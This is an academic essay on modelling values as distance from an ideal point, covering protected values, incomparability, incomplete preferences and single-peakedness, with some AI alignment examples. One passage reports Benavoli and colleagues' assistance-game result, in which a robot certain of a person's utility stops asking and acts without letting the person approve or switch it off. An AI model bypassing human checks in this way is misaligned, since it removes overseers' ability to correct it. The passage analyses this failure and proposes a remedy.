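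In their own method, the decision maker states a veto level and a desired level for each criterion. The analyst discards any option below a veto level and gives no credit for scores beyond the desired level. When they set the veto levels in their example to 20 and the desired levels to the best observed scores, A8 drops out, A7 rises from third place to first, and A5 falls from first to third. Fixed levels prevent a new option from reversing the order of the others, but the order then depends on the levels the decision maker chooses.

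### Values that refuse trade-offs

A veto level excludes options that fall below a minimum on some value and allows ordinary trade-offs above it. Distance can rank the options that pass, but it cannot reproduce the veto if small changes in an option must produce small changes in distance. Gains on other values can make up for a small loss on the protected value while the option stays above the minimum, but no gain is enough once it falls below.

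A side constraint, a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick, restricts what a person may do instead of ranking outcomes. Someone who accepts a side constraint against killing may not kill one person even to stop others from killing five. *Protected Values* (1997) proposes that the values people refuse to trade are often rules of this kind, about actions and not their consequences. A map whose axes record only consequences gives cutting down a forest the same position as failing to save it, so it needs another axis for what the person did.

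Lexical priority puts one value entirely before another, as in the earlier example of ranking options by safety and using helpfulness only to break ties. No utility function can represent such a ranking when both values vary continuously, as the economist Gérard Debreu argued. The ranking is also hard to defend in that case. Exact ties in safety would almost never occur, so helpfulness would hardly ever matter, and the smallest gain in safety would justify any loss of helpfulness.

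A standard reply is that real choices involve finitely many options, so a large enough finite weight gives the same ranking as lexical priority. Suppose safety comes in steps of 0.01 between 0 and 1, helpfulness can take any value between 0 and 1 and has a weight of 1, and the ideal is 1 on both. Under weighted city-block distance, any weight on safety above 100 is enough, because one step of safety then outweighs the full range of helpfulness. Under weighted squared straight-line distance, the weight must exceed 10,000, because the first step away from perfect safety adds 0.0001 to the squared shortfall before weighting. Halving the steps doubles the first threshold and quadruples the second, so no single weight works for every step size.

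A large weight on safety fails to imitate lexical priority when options involve risk. With city-block distance and a weight of 101, losing one step of safety lowers utility by 1.01, and going from useless to fully helpful raises it by 1. A person who maximises expected utility would refuse that exchange if the loss were certain but accept it if the loss had a 90 percent chance. Raising the weight to a million only lowers the acceptable chance to just under one in 10,000. A person who gives safety true lexical priority would accept no chance of the loss. Some AI safety researchers have proposed non-Archimedean utilities, which can represent this priority by allowing one value to outweigh any finite amount of another.

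### How firm are the refusals?

People react to some trade-offs as though they were forbidden, not just undesirable. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports experiments in which trade-offs that put a price on sacred values provoked moral outrage and a need for moral cleansing.

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) tested refusals with real money. They asked 43 adults to choose between paired statements, on topics ranging from whether they preferred Coke or Pepsi to whether they were willing to kill an innocent person. Participants could then name a price between $1 and $100 for signing a document that contradicted their choice, or refuse to sell. On average, they put about 59 percent of their answers up for sale. Most responses were either a price of $1 or a refusal, with few in between. When participants answered again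 6 to 14 months later, they gave the same answer for 96 percent of the values they had refused to sell.

The gap in the middle of the responses to this experiment suggests that many people sort their values into those that have a price and those that don't, at least for sums up to $100. A refusal might only mean a price above $100, since nobody could ask for more, but if sacred values were simply expensive, we would expect more prices near the top of the range.

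The refusals weaken when researchers challenge them. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports seven small studies. In the first, an interviewer asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest. The students called 57 percent of the actions unacceptable however great the benefits. When the interviewer asked them to imagine benefits that would justify these actions, they could in about half the cases, but they changed their answer in only 10 percent. In a later study with 63 people, the same kind of challenge reduced the share of items treated as protected values from 48 to 34 percent, while the share among unchallenged items hardly changed.

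These changes don't always show an exchange rate between two values. Most of the counterexamples in the later study involved trading things of the same kind, such as lives for lives or species for species. Someone who would sacrifice one species to save ten may still refuse to sacrifice it for money.

Baron and Leshner's studies of risk bear more directly on large finite weights. They asked 49 people to act as regulators and decide whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harms such as deaths or extinctions. Participants sometimes said that a harm was unacceptable at any probability, or that the wheat was unacceptable even without the harm. When the benefit was certain, participants who said this still approved the wheat 43 percent of the time if the chance of harm was one in ten million, but only 7.5 percent of the time if it was one in ten. Giving lexical priority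 to avoiding the harm would rule out approval at both probabilities.

The participants might have treated one in ten million as zero. But in another study, with 52 people, approval also depended on the number of instances of harm, which should not matter if even one is unacceptable. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". Their samples were small and mostly students, so the percentages are less reliable than the finding that refusals depend on probability and amount.

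If people dislike a forbidden trade but will still make it, a researcher can model the dislike as a penalty. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, using two experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 708 people each made 14 choices between health insurance policies that differed in monthly premiums and patient deaths. The standard model gives each death and each euro a fixed weight. Smeele and colleagues added a penalty for any policy that costs less than its alternative but results in more patient deaths.

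Adding the penalty improved the model's fit and lowered the estimated amount respondents would pay to save 1,000 lives from €1.98 to €0.57 a month. Under the new model, they would also pay about €20 a month to avoid choosing a policy that cut premiums below their current level but led to more deaths. In the standard model, their dislike of making this trade had been included in the value they placed on saving additional lives.

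But people differed widely. Smeele and colleagues divided the respondents into three groups, whose willingness to pay for 1,000 lives ranged from €0.17 to €2.98. In the second experiment, 691 people chose between organ transplant policies, and the average penalty was not statistically significant.

A penalty of this kind is finite, but distance from an ideal point still can't represent it, because the penalty depends on the alternative as well as on the policy itself. Suppose policy X changes nothing, policy Y saves €15 a month and causes 5,000 more deaths, and policy Z saves €30 a month and causes 10,000 more deaths. Under the average estimates from the insurance experiment, the €15 saving from X to Y outweighs the deaths but not the deaths and the penalty together, so the model favours X over Y. The model also favours Y over Z, because the step between them is the same size. Going straight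 from X to Z doubles the saving and the deaths but incurs the penalty only once, so the model favours Z over X, completing a cycle that no distance from an ideal point can reproduce.

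## What if some options cannot be compared?

People sometimes can't compare two options. Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying at home with his mother, and who found neither option better. Someone in this position may also deny that the two options are equally good. Distance from an ideal point can't represent that judgment, because either one option is closer or both are equally far away.

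Philosophers have used "incommensurable" for several such difficulties, not all of which rule out a distance. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends reserving the word for values that no common unit can measure. For instance, nobody can say that fairness is 20 units more valuable than pleasure. Options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls such options incommensurable too.

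Options can be comparable even if the values behind them lack a common unit. As Chang notes, we can rank things first, second and third without any unit. An author with no exchange rate between candour and kindness may still know which of two sets of comments they prefer. If the author can rank finitely many sets of comments, some utility function reproduces that ranking, though its numbers imply exchange rates the author never stated. Incomparable options are a more serious problem, because they leave no complete ranking to reproduce.

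### The small-improvement argument

The main argument that some options really are incomparable involves slightly improving one of them. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) illustrates it with two particular careers, A in corporate law and B in philosophy.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A⁺, the same legal career with $1,000 more in salary, is better than A.
3. A⁺ is not better than B.
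4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A⁺ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.

The philosopher Joseph Raz made the same argument in 1986 about a lawyer and a clarinettist. He concluded that such options are incomparable, and thought that some relationships depend on our treating certain options as incomparable. Suppose someone offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. In Raz's view, regarding companionship and money as incomparable is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He doesn't mean that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason, which he denies.

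A sceptic can reply that one career is better or the two are exactly equal, and we just don't know which. Chang answers with a case where ignorance is an unlikely explanation. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. You are the authority on how the drinks taste to you, so it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. Careers are less clear-cut, but Chang argues that if careful people keep judging that neither option is better, the sceptic must explain why they all make the same mistake.

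Chang also gives a version that doesn't rely on judging any particular pair. Imagine a legal career that is worse than B, with a salary that rises a dollar at a time until the career is better than B. If one dollar can't turn a worse career into a better one, some career X in this series is neither better nor worse than B. X can't be equal to B, because then 50 cents less would make it worse than B and 50 cents more would make it better, so a dollar would turn a worse career into a better one.

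John Broome thinks vagueness fully explains this case, which resembles the old puzzle in which no single hair makes the difference between being bald and not. "Better than", like "bald", has borderline cases. In his view, one of the ordinary relations holds between the careers, but it is indeterminate which. Broome also argued that vagueness rules out true incomparability, but other philosophers have since found many counterexamples to the principle he used. The vagueness reading can hold without that principle. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

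Chang thinks the careers are on a par, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Her argument starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other or exactly as creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to someone with hardly any talent, each slightly worse than the one before in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so those two are comparable. She holds that a small change in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable. If so, we can work back up the series and conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo, even though none of the three usual relations holds between them. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable with" is vague, so the argument exploits vagueness in the same way as the puzzle about baldness.

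These views have different consequences for measuring distance. If the sceptic is right, there may be a single ideal point that the person just hasn't found. If Broome is right, there are many ways to make "better" precise, and each could have its own ideal point. If Raz or Chang is right, some pairs of options cannot be placed in a complete ranking, even by someone who knows everything.

### Why no metric helps

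Distances from an ideal point p are real numbers, so under any metric either one of two options is better or they are equally good. Equal distance also cannot represent incomparability. If A and B are equally far from p and A⁺ is nearer than A, then A⁺ is also nearer than B. In the argument above, however, a small improvement to A does not make it better than B.

Distance does a little better with a threshold, so that x counts as better than y only if it is nearer to the ideal by more than one unit. Put A at distance 10, A⁺ at 8.8 and B at 9.4. A⁺ is then better than A, and B is too close to both to be better or worse than either. But a second improvement of the same size gives a career at distance 7.6, which is 1.8 units nearer than B and therefore better. Two successive improvements always cover more than two units, so no option can be within one unit of both the first career and the last.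 The threshold also implies that an extra dollar of pay doesn't make a career better if it moves the career less than one unit nearer to the ideal. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use a threshold like this to model people who can't tell similar options apart. They attribute proper incomparability instead to a person's having several competing utility functions.

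### A set of ideal points

One possible repair is to use more than one ideal point. Suppose someone wants advice from a chatbot and sees good reasons for both a frank answer and a cautious one, neither with any padding. With caution on the horizontal axis and padding on the vertical, the frank ideal is at (0, 0) and the cautious one is at (4, 0). Let K be the set containing both points, and call x better than y only if x is nearer to every point in K.

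| Answer | Distance from (0, 0) | Distance from (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x = (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| z = (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 3.04 |
| z⁺ = (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |

Cutting the padding turns z into z⁺, which is nearer to both ideals and therefore better. But both z and z⁺ are nearer than x to the frank ideal and further from the cautious one, so neither is comparable with x. A single ideal point couldn't produce this pattern. The pattern also holds when z is improved in several steps. For example, (1, 0.25) is better than z and worse than z⁺, and x is incomparable with all three.

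With straight-line distance, an answer that is nearer than another to both ideals is also nearer to every point between them. The rule therefore gives the same verdicts when K contains the whole segment from (0, 0) to (4, 0). Any answer off the segment is worse than the closest answer on it. No answer beats one on the segment, because the better answer would have to be nearer to every point on the segment, including the point where the other answer lies. The best answers are therefore the unpadded ones from frank to cautious, and none of them is better than another. A larger K can leave more comparisons open, and a K with one member brings back the complete ranking.

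The set can represent more than one of the readings above. For Broome, each point could be one way of making "better" precise. For Wlodek Rabinowicz, one option is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if we may rationally prefer either. The points in K are then the ideals that a reasonable person may adopt. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Rabinowicz notes that a list of numbers might represent options that no single number can. Each row of the table is such a list.

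Economists reached a more general version of the same idea. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of utility for people who can't compare every pair of options. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, studied preferences over lotteries, which give each prize some probability. Under fairly mild mathematical conditions, a person who satisfies the other standard axioms of expected utility has a set U of utility functions such that

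$$P \succsim Q \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_Q[u] \ \text{ for every } u \in U$$

where P ≿ Q means that lottery P is at least as good as lottery Q. If we use the negative squared distance from each point in K as a utility function, K becomes a set of this kind. But the theorem doesn't say that the functions have peaks. Incomplete preferences no more guarantee a set of ideal points than complete ones guarantee a single point.

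Squared distance and plain distance agree about every choice between answers that the person is certain to get, but they can disagree about lotteries. A coin toss between the two ideal answers has an average squared distance of 8 from each ideal, and the compromise x has a squared distance of 4 from each. So with squared distance, a person who can't compare x with either ideal answer still prefers x to the coin toss. With plain distance, the averages are 2 and 2, and the toss is exactly as good as x.

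The same theory handles a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose options A and B are incomparable, and A⁺ and B⁺ are slightly better versions of them. One gamble gives you A⁺ on heads and B⁺ on tails, and the other gives you B on heads and A on tails. However the coin lands, the two prizes are incomparable, so it is hard to say why the gamble with the improved prizes is better. But every utility function in the set gives that gamble a higher average, because A⁺ is better than A and B⁺ is better than B. The unanimity rule therefore favors the gamble with the improved prizes, which is also the one Hare thinks we should take.

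### Can someone exploit the gaps?

People with incomplete preferences seem vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together lose money. Suppose a woman has the better-paid legal career, A⁺. She may switch to philosophy, B, since neither is better. Later she may switch from B to the worse-paid legal career, A, for the same reason. She will then pay a small fee to return to A⁺, so she ends up with the career she started with and has lost the fee.

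This money pump is weaker than the one for cyclic preferences, because people with cyclic preferences want to make every trade in the cycle. The woman in the example is permitted to switch to B and then to A, but she doesn't prefer to, and she loses nothing if she keeps what she has.

It is still unclear what should stop her. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes partly to Nien-hê Hsieh, is that careers reward commitment. People who keep switching don't get what made either career worth choosing, and pursuing one may change what they value. This reply works less well for shares or holiday bookings, which people can exchange without such a loss. Broome argues more generally that when the woman chose philosophy over the better-paid legal career, she also decided against every worse legal career, so she shouldn't accept A later unless she disowns her first decision.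 Chang holds that when options are on a par, we can create a reason to stick with one by committing ourselves to it.

Broome's rule blocks the pump, but it makes the right choice depend on past choices. A woman who has only held B may take A, but one who gave up A⁺ for B may not take A. Choosing by distance from an ideal point never requires a record of past choices, while a system that chooses by unanimity must either keep one or refuse to switch between incomparable options.

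### What choices reveal

Suppose you choose a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives three explanations. You may have preferred Lisbon all along, found the cities incomparable and picked one arbitrarily, or found the choice hard at first and then formed a preference by deliberating. The record of your choice would be the same in all three cases, and also if you thought the cities equally good and tossed a coin. An AI system that learns to imitate your choices only from such records can't distinguish these cases.

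Several choices together provide more information. Suppose people choose A⁺ over A 95 percent of the time, but split evenly between A and B and between A⁺ and B. No Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these rates, because the even splits require B to have the same score as both A and A⁺, while the 95 percent rate requires A⁺ to score about three points more than A. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting model gives A⁺ a lead of about 1.3 points over A and puts B halfway between them. It predicts that people choose A⁺ over A only 79 percent of the time and over B 66 percent of the time.

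A misfit like this suggests that the options may be incomparable, but doesn't prove it. People may have a complete ranking but judge similar options more reliably than dissimilar ones. Asking them directly is also difficult. Wang considers adding an "incommensurable" button to surveys, but doubts that most respondents could distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty.

Standard optimisation methods don't detect the difference either. A system that maximises one weighted score treats every pair of options as comparable. Other methods compute the Pareto frontier, the set of options that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. Wang observes that preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be on such a frontier, although nobody finds that choice hard. Points on an indifference curve, which are equally good by definition, can also be on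 a Pareto frontier.

Wang proposes giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights and having it treat a choice as settled only when all of them agree. Each reward model corresponds to a point in K. The proposal doesn't assume that one of the models is correct, as a probability distribution over them would. Wang presents it as a conceptual sketch and does not test it.

Benavoli and colleagues show how forced choices could do harm in an assistance game, a model in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but must learn it from their choices. The robot can carry out a new plan, leave things as they are, or ask the person, who can approve the plan or switch the robot off. If the person never errs, asking is never worse than acting alone. But suppose the robot is certain the plan is worth 10 to the person and the status quo 8, and expects the person to choose correctly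 80 percent of the time. Asking is then worth 9.6 on average, so the robot goes ahead without asking. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, a robot that used a single best estimate of the person's utility never asked.

A person may instead have two competing utility functions and be forced to choose every time. Benavoli and colleagues assume that this person weights the two functions slightly differently on each occasion, and so sometimes reverses a choice. The robot interprets these reversals as mistakes, and if it has no doubt about the person's utility, it again stops asking. If the person is allowed to answer that two options are incomparable, the robot can learn both utility functions, and asking is again never worse than acting alone.

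The result depends on how the robot interprets the reversals. It treats the average weighting as what the person really wants and every departure from it as an error, but incomparability calls that assumption into question. The harm is also clearest for a robot with no uncertainty. "Never worse" is a weaker guarantee here than in the game with one utility function, because asking may now be incomparable with acting. Still, the remedy looks practical. In another simulation, Benavoli and colleagues recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 choices among 60 options, up to changes that preserve each function's order. The simulated person could keep both options when each was better in one respect, and made no errors, though real respondents might.

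### Acting without a common scale

An agent that finds two options incomparable must still act. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this defeats any fixed representation of human values. Spizzirri starts from Isaiah Berlin's claim that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, and infers that no utility function can represent them completely. Keeping a Pareto frontier only postpones the problem, according to Spizzirri, because when the system acts it must weight the values, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. Spizzirri adds that specifying how people want such conflicts resolved would not help, because those higher-order preferences also conflict.

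Berlin's claim that values are incommensurable doesn't establish that some options are incomparable, which is what Spizzirri needs. Values without a common unit can still yield a complete ranking, as with the author who has no exchange rate for candour but knows which comments are better. According to Chang, Berlin meant something weaker still by "incommensurable", that the values can't all be fully realised together. The small-improvement argument supports incomparability more directly.

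Spizzirri also counts arbitrary picking as giving up on alignment, which is right if the system picks from everything available. But the economist Amartya Sen defends a standard on which a choice is justified as long as no alternative is better. A chatbot that follows K and picks at random among the unpadded answers meets this standard, since the person whose ideals are in K cannot complain that another answer was better. The chatbot can still go wrong over a series of choices, as the money pump shows. Random picking may also be inappropriate when the stakes are high, as in the case of Sartre's student, which few people would want a machine to settle at random.

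Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, takes nearly the opposite position from Spizzirri, holding that human and artificial values can be aligned only in a common space with a metric. Bontempi's method infers an agent's trade-offs from its behaviour. Consider a car that brakes whenever its estimate of danger passes some threshold. A lower threshold makes it brake for more real hazards, which raises its true positive rate (TPR), but also for more harmless objects, which raises its false positive rate (FPR). If the car's threshold minimises its expected loss, the gain and the cost of a tiny change must balance, which gives

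$$\frac{\text{loss from a false alarm}}{\text{loss from a missed hazard}} = \frac{\Delta\text{TPR}}{\Delta\text{FPR}} \times \frac{P(\text{hazard})}{P(\text{no hazard})}$$

Suppose 1 percent of objects are hazards and lowering the threshold slightly would raise both rates by the same amount. The car then behaves as though missing a hazard were 99 times as bad as braking unnecessarily. In a simulation of 20 agents with known loss ratios, Bontempi recovered the ratios from the agents' behaviour. A second simulation compared ten ways of driving 250 kilometres in four hours by how changes in speed affected the risks of an accident and of arriving late.

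The method can expose trade-offs that a car's owner would never have noticed. Bontempi imagines a car trained in the Arizona desert and sold in Naples, where the streets are far more crowded. Bontempi argues that a driver who accepts the car's driving style there implicitly puts a lower weight on human life than its designers did. But this assumes the driver endorses the trade-off, and a driver may accept a car because no better one is available.

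The method also can't show that two options are incomparable, because it assumes that behaviour minimises a weighted sum. K meets Bontempi's requirement of a common space with a metric and still leaves some options incomparable. Only the weighted sum makes every pair comparable. If we add up the squared distances from the two ideals with equal weights, x = (2, 0) is the best answer. If the frank ideal has three times the weight of the cautious one, z⁺ = (1, 0) is the best. Someone who finds these answers incomparable might pick x on Monday and z⁺ on Tuesday, and using Bontempi's kind of inference, we would infer that the weight they give to frankness relative to caution had tripled.

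## Are moral preferences single-peaked?

A person may be able to compare every pair of options and still not have single-peaked preferences, which decline on either side of one favourite. Suppose someone thinks a country should either win a war or withdraw from it, and that fighting on without a decision is worse than both. If we arrange the three policies by how much force they use, this person likes the middle one least. Ranking the policies by their distance from a point on that line can't produce this order, wherever we put the point.

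List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) point out in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* that any single ranking without ties has one peak if the options are rearranged along a line to suit it. Single-peakedness therefore excludes some rankings only if something other than the ranking fixes the order of the options, as percentages do for tax rates, or if the same order has to fit many people.

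### How many people fit one line?

A ranking is single-peaked on a line exactly when it has no valley, according to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022). A valley is an option that the person ranks below something on its left and something on its right. In a large group, somebody will probably have a valley on any line we draw, so List and colleagues measure how close the group comes. If n is the number of people and m is the largest number whose rankings all fit the same line, proximity to single-peakedness is

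$$S = \frac{m}{n}$$

Computer scientists count the people whose preferences don't fit the single-peaked pattern, whom *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) calls mavericks. A group of 100 people with an S of 0.8 has 20 mavericks.

S can never fall to zero. On a given line, the option a person ranks last must sit at one of the two ends, because anywhere else it would be a valley. If we remove it, the option ranked second to last must sit at one of the two ends of what remains. Continuing until one option is left takes k − 1 choices between two ends, so 2ᵏ⁻¹ of the k! possible rankings of k options fit the line. With four options, that is 8 rankings out of 24, one more than distance allows when the options have fixed positions. By symmetry, each ranking also fits 2ᵏ⁻¹ of the k! possible lines. The average line therefore fits this share of any group, and the best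 line fits at least as many:

$$S \ge \frac{2^{k-1}}{k!}$$

The floor for S is 2/3 with three options, 1/3 with four and 2/15 with five. So an S of 0.67 shows no common structure if people ranked three options, but a good deal if they ranked five. With three options, a ranking fits a line as long as the middle option isn't last, so S is high whenever there is an option that few people rank last.

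Real elections with a very high S tend to be uninteresting because nearly all the voters have the same favourite, so placing them on a line shows little about how they disagree. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found that elections that are single-peaked, or become so after the removal of up to 19 voters, have fewer than two different first choices on average. Surveys of policy opinion look more promising. The political scientist Anthony Fowler told the Niskanen Center that a single ideological dimension summarises the views of about three quarters of American respondents well. But a dimension that summarises someone's answers across many issues may not predict how they rank all the options on any one of them.

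### Does discussion bring people onto one line?

List and colleagues used nine deliberative polls to test whether deliberation raises S. In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public, bring participants together for a weekend of small-group discussions and questions to experts, and then interview them again. Participants ranked three to five options on thirteen issues, which List and colleagues sorted by how much public attention each had already received (its salience).

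| Salience | Issues | Mean S before | Mean S after | Rescaled before | Rescaled after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | 0.627 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | 0.424 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | 0.745 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The rescaled columns set the floor at 0 and a perfect fit at 1, which makes issues with different numbers of options easier to compare. Across all thirteen issues, S rose by 0.101 on average. It rose by 0.134 on the ten low- or moderate-salience issues and fell by 0.006 on the three high-salience ones, which were the future of the British monarchy, the Australian head of state and an airport in New Haven, Connecticut.

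List and colleagues explain the rise by what they call meta-agreement, which is agreement about what people are disagreeing over. In a discussion of energy, for example, people may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and natural gas is in between. Someone who cares most about the environment then ranks wind first, gas second and coal third, while someone who cares most about cost reverses the order, so neither ranks gas last.

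The data don't support the simpler explanation that the political theorist Ian Shapiro would expect, in which people come to agree on the answer and a common line follows automatically. Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. If anything, agreement fell on the issues where S rose most.

Another critic, Jonathan Aldred, suggested that participants may just copy the rankings of politicians they identify with. List and colleagues reply that S rose by 0.147 among participants who did well on factual questions at the end, compared with 0.052 among the others. This makes blind copying less likely but doesn't rule out copying, since well-informed people are also better placed to know where politicians stand. The organisers' briefing materials may also have contributed, because everyone read the same summary of the arguments. The discussions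 themselves seem to have raised S too. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed tax sharing first. In both groups, S for tax sharing rose largely or entirely during the period when that group discussed it.

Deliberation can also change which line fits best. Before the Australian poll, the best line put a directly elected president between the Queen and a president appointed by parliament. Afterwards, the best line put the appointed president in the middle. S fell from 0.828 to 0.776, partly because many less-informed participants still had rankings that fitted the old line. Anyone who had estimated ideal points from the first interviews would have needed to reorder the options on the line as well as move the points.

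Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated deliberation on a computer and found that it tends to move groups towards single-plateaued preferences, in which several neighbouring options are tied for best. For example, someone might be equally content with a foreign aid budget of 4, 5 or 6 percent and like other budgets less the further they lie outside that range. Distance from one ideal point can't represent this or any other tie for first place. In the simulations, deliberation also made group preferences less coherent when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions.

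### When the middle option comes last

The political scientist Patrick Egan studied policy problems that people think the government is handling badly and that have credible alternatives to both the left and the right of current policy. In national surveys designed for the purpose, many Americans wanted the government to do something and preferred both alternatives to the moderate status quo, so their preferences were double-peaked on the left–right line. *Facility Location with Double-peaked Preferences* (Filos-Ratsikas, Li and colleagues, 2015) lists education, health care, illegal immigration and foreign oil among the issues on which Egan found this pattern.

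They also describe Egan's use of surveys from 1964 to 1970 about the Vietnam War. Respondents could favour pulling out entirely, keeping troops in Vietnam while trying to end the war, or taking a stronger stand. A considerable fraction ranked the middle option, the policy at the time, below both others.

A deliberation about the New Haven airport gives an idea of how common such rankings can be even when the options have a natural order. The best-fitting order ran from expanding passenger service, through leaving it as it was, to ending it. Before deliberation, 23 percent of participants ranked the middle option, the status quo, last or tied for last, and afterwards 19 percent did.

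Coombs explained single peaks by arguing that benefits level off while drawbacks escalate. This suggests why double peaks occur, since some benefits arrive only once a policy goes far enough. *Facility Location with Public Locations and Private Doubly-Peaked Costs* (2025) gives the example of parents who would like a town to spend either a lot on public schools, so that they can use them, or very little, so that they pay less tax and can afford private ones. Moderate spending leaves them with a higher tax bill and a school they don't want.

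Sometimes a different axis removes the second peak. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues imagine a parent who wants a primary school five minutes' walk away, near enough for the children to walk but far enough to avoid the noise. This parent has two ideal locations on the street, one on each side of the house, but only one peak, at five minutes, when the axis is walking time.

An extra axis can do the same for Egan's voters. If ideology is the horizontal axis and effectiveness the vertical one, a left-wing policy might be at (−1, 2), the status quo at (0, 0) and a right-wing policy at (1, 2). A voter whose ideal is an effective, slightly left-of-centre policy at (−0.2, 2) is 0.8 from the left-wing policy, 1.2 from the right-wing one and about 2.0 from the status quo. This voter has a single ideal point, but their preferences have two peaks when plotted on the left–right axis alone.

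### What counts as evidence about morals?

Almost all of this evidence concerns policy. War and tax sharing raise moral questions, but how people rank the policy options may reflect their own interests, or their guesses about what would work, as much as their moral views.

In three of the deliberative polls, all in Texas, participants ranked broad goals for the electricity supply, which are closer to values. The goals included keeping costs down, protecting the environment and meeting everyone's basic needs. These polls covered the three issues of moderate salience in the table, and their rescaled S was the lowest of any group before deliberation. In the two polls with five goals, the best line fitted only about a quarter of participants before deliberation and about a third afterwards. Such goals have no obvious order along a line, since meeting basic needs isn't midway between low costs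 and a clean environment. A good fit for degrees of one policy therefore gives little reason to expect a good fit for a list of different values.

Surveys that ask people how much of something is right don't show whether their preferences are single-peaked either. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) observes that a single unconstrained answer on a numerical scale reveals little about the preferences behind it. A person who says that 5 percent is the right aid budget might still prefer 10 percent to 6. To find out, a researcher has to rule out the person's favourite answer and see what they choose instead. If aid can't exceed 3 percent, a person with a single peak at 5 should choose 3, and if it must be at least 8 percent, they should choose 8. The paper proposes an index of whether a person's answers under limits like these fit any single-peaked preference.

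Few moral surveys are this thorough, so the available evidence is indirect. How much we can conclude from it depends on the kind of moral question, because we have reason to expect a peak only for some kinds.

### A mean between extremes

The oldest argument for single-peaked moral preferences is Aristotle's doctrine of the mean. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes each virtue of character as lying between a vice of excess and a vice of deficiency. Courage lies between rashness and cowardice, and generosity between wastefulness and stinginess. He compares acting well to hitting a target, which one can miss in many ways but hit in only one.

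Aristotle's doctrine of the mean supports single-peakedness better than it supports distance. Aristotle says that one of the two vices opposed to a virtue is often worse than the other. Cowardice, for instance, is further from courage than rashness is. Stretching one side of the scale would record this judgement without explaining it. The mean also varies from person to person. If ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two is too little, Aristotle says, a trainer won't automatically prescribe six, which might be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. And getting anger right means being angry with the right people, at the right time and for the right reason, as well as to the right degree. An Aristotelian ideal point would therefore need many dimensions and would change with the circumstances.

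The New Haven tax-sharing question is a reasonable test of whether people look for a mean between extremes, because it concerned how much towns owe one another. The options ran from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to compulsory sharing. With deliberation, S rose from 0.515 to 0.803, the largest increase on any issue, and the share of first choices going to the two middle options rose from 52 to 73 percent. We would expect this if people came to see both extremes as mistakes, though they may also have thought compulsion politically impossible.

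Abortion is a harder case, because the public debate often presents only two sides. The newsletter Slow Boring cites polls in which a strong majority of Americans opposed overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion until a fetus could survive outside the womb, at roughly 24 weeks. Majorities also wanted to ban abortion after the first trimester, which *Roe* did not allow. A single peak can explain both views, though the newsletter treats them as inconsistent. Someone whose ideal limit is 15 weeks is 2 weeks from a first-trimester limit of 13 weeks, 9 weeks from *Roe* and 15 weeks from a total ban, so they would prefer the first-trimester limit to *Roe*, and *Roe* to a total ban.

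### Wrongs of which less is always better

Aristotle exempted acts such as murder and theft from his doctrine of the mean because they have no right amount. The same is true of cruelty, but we can still use an ideal point for it because cruelty, unlike wealth, has a natural limit. The ideal is zero, and ranking options by their distance from zero is the same as ranking them by how cruel they are.

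If everyone also agreed on how bad different wrongs are, one line, with the least serious wrong at one end, would fit everyone. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, provide evidence of such agreement. They showed nearly 4,000 people in Britain and the United States pairs drawn from 74 short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which in each pair was worse. One pair contrasted a man who lied about how many days he had taken off work with a man who left his dog out in the rain as punishment. The estimated order of severity was almost the same on the political left and right, with a correlation of 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States.

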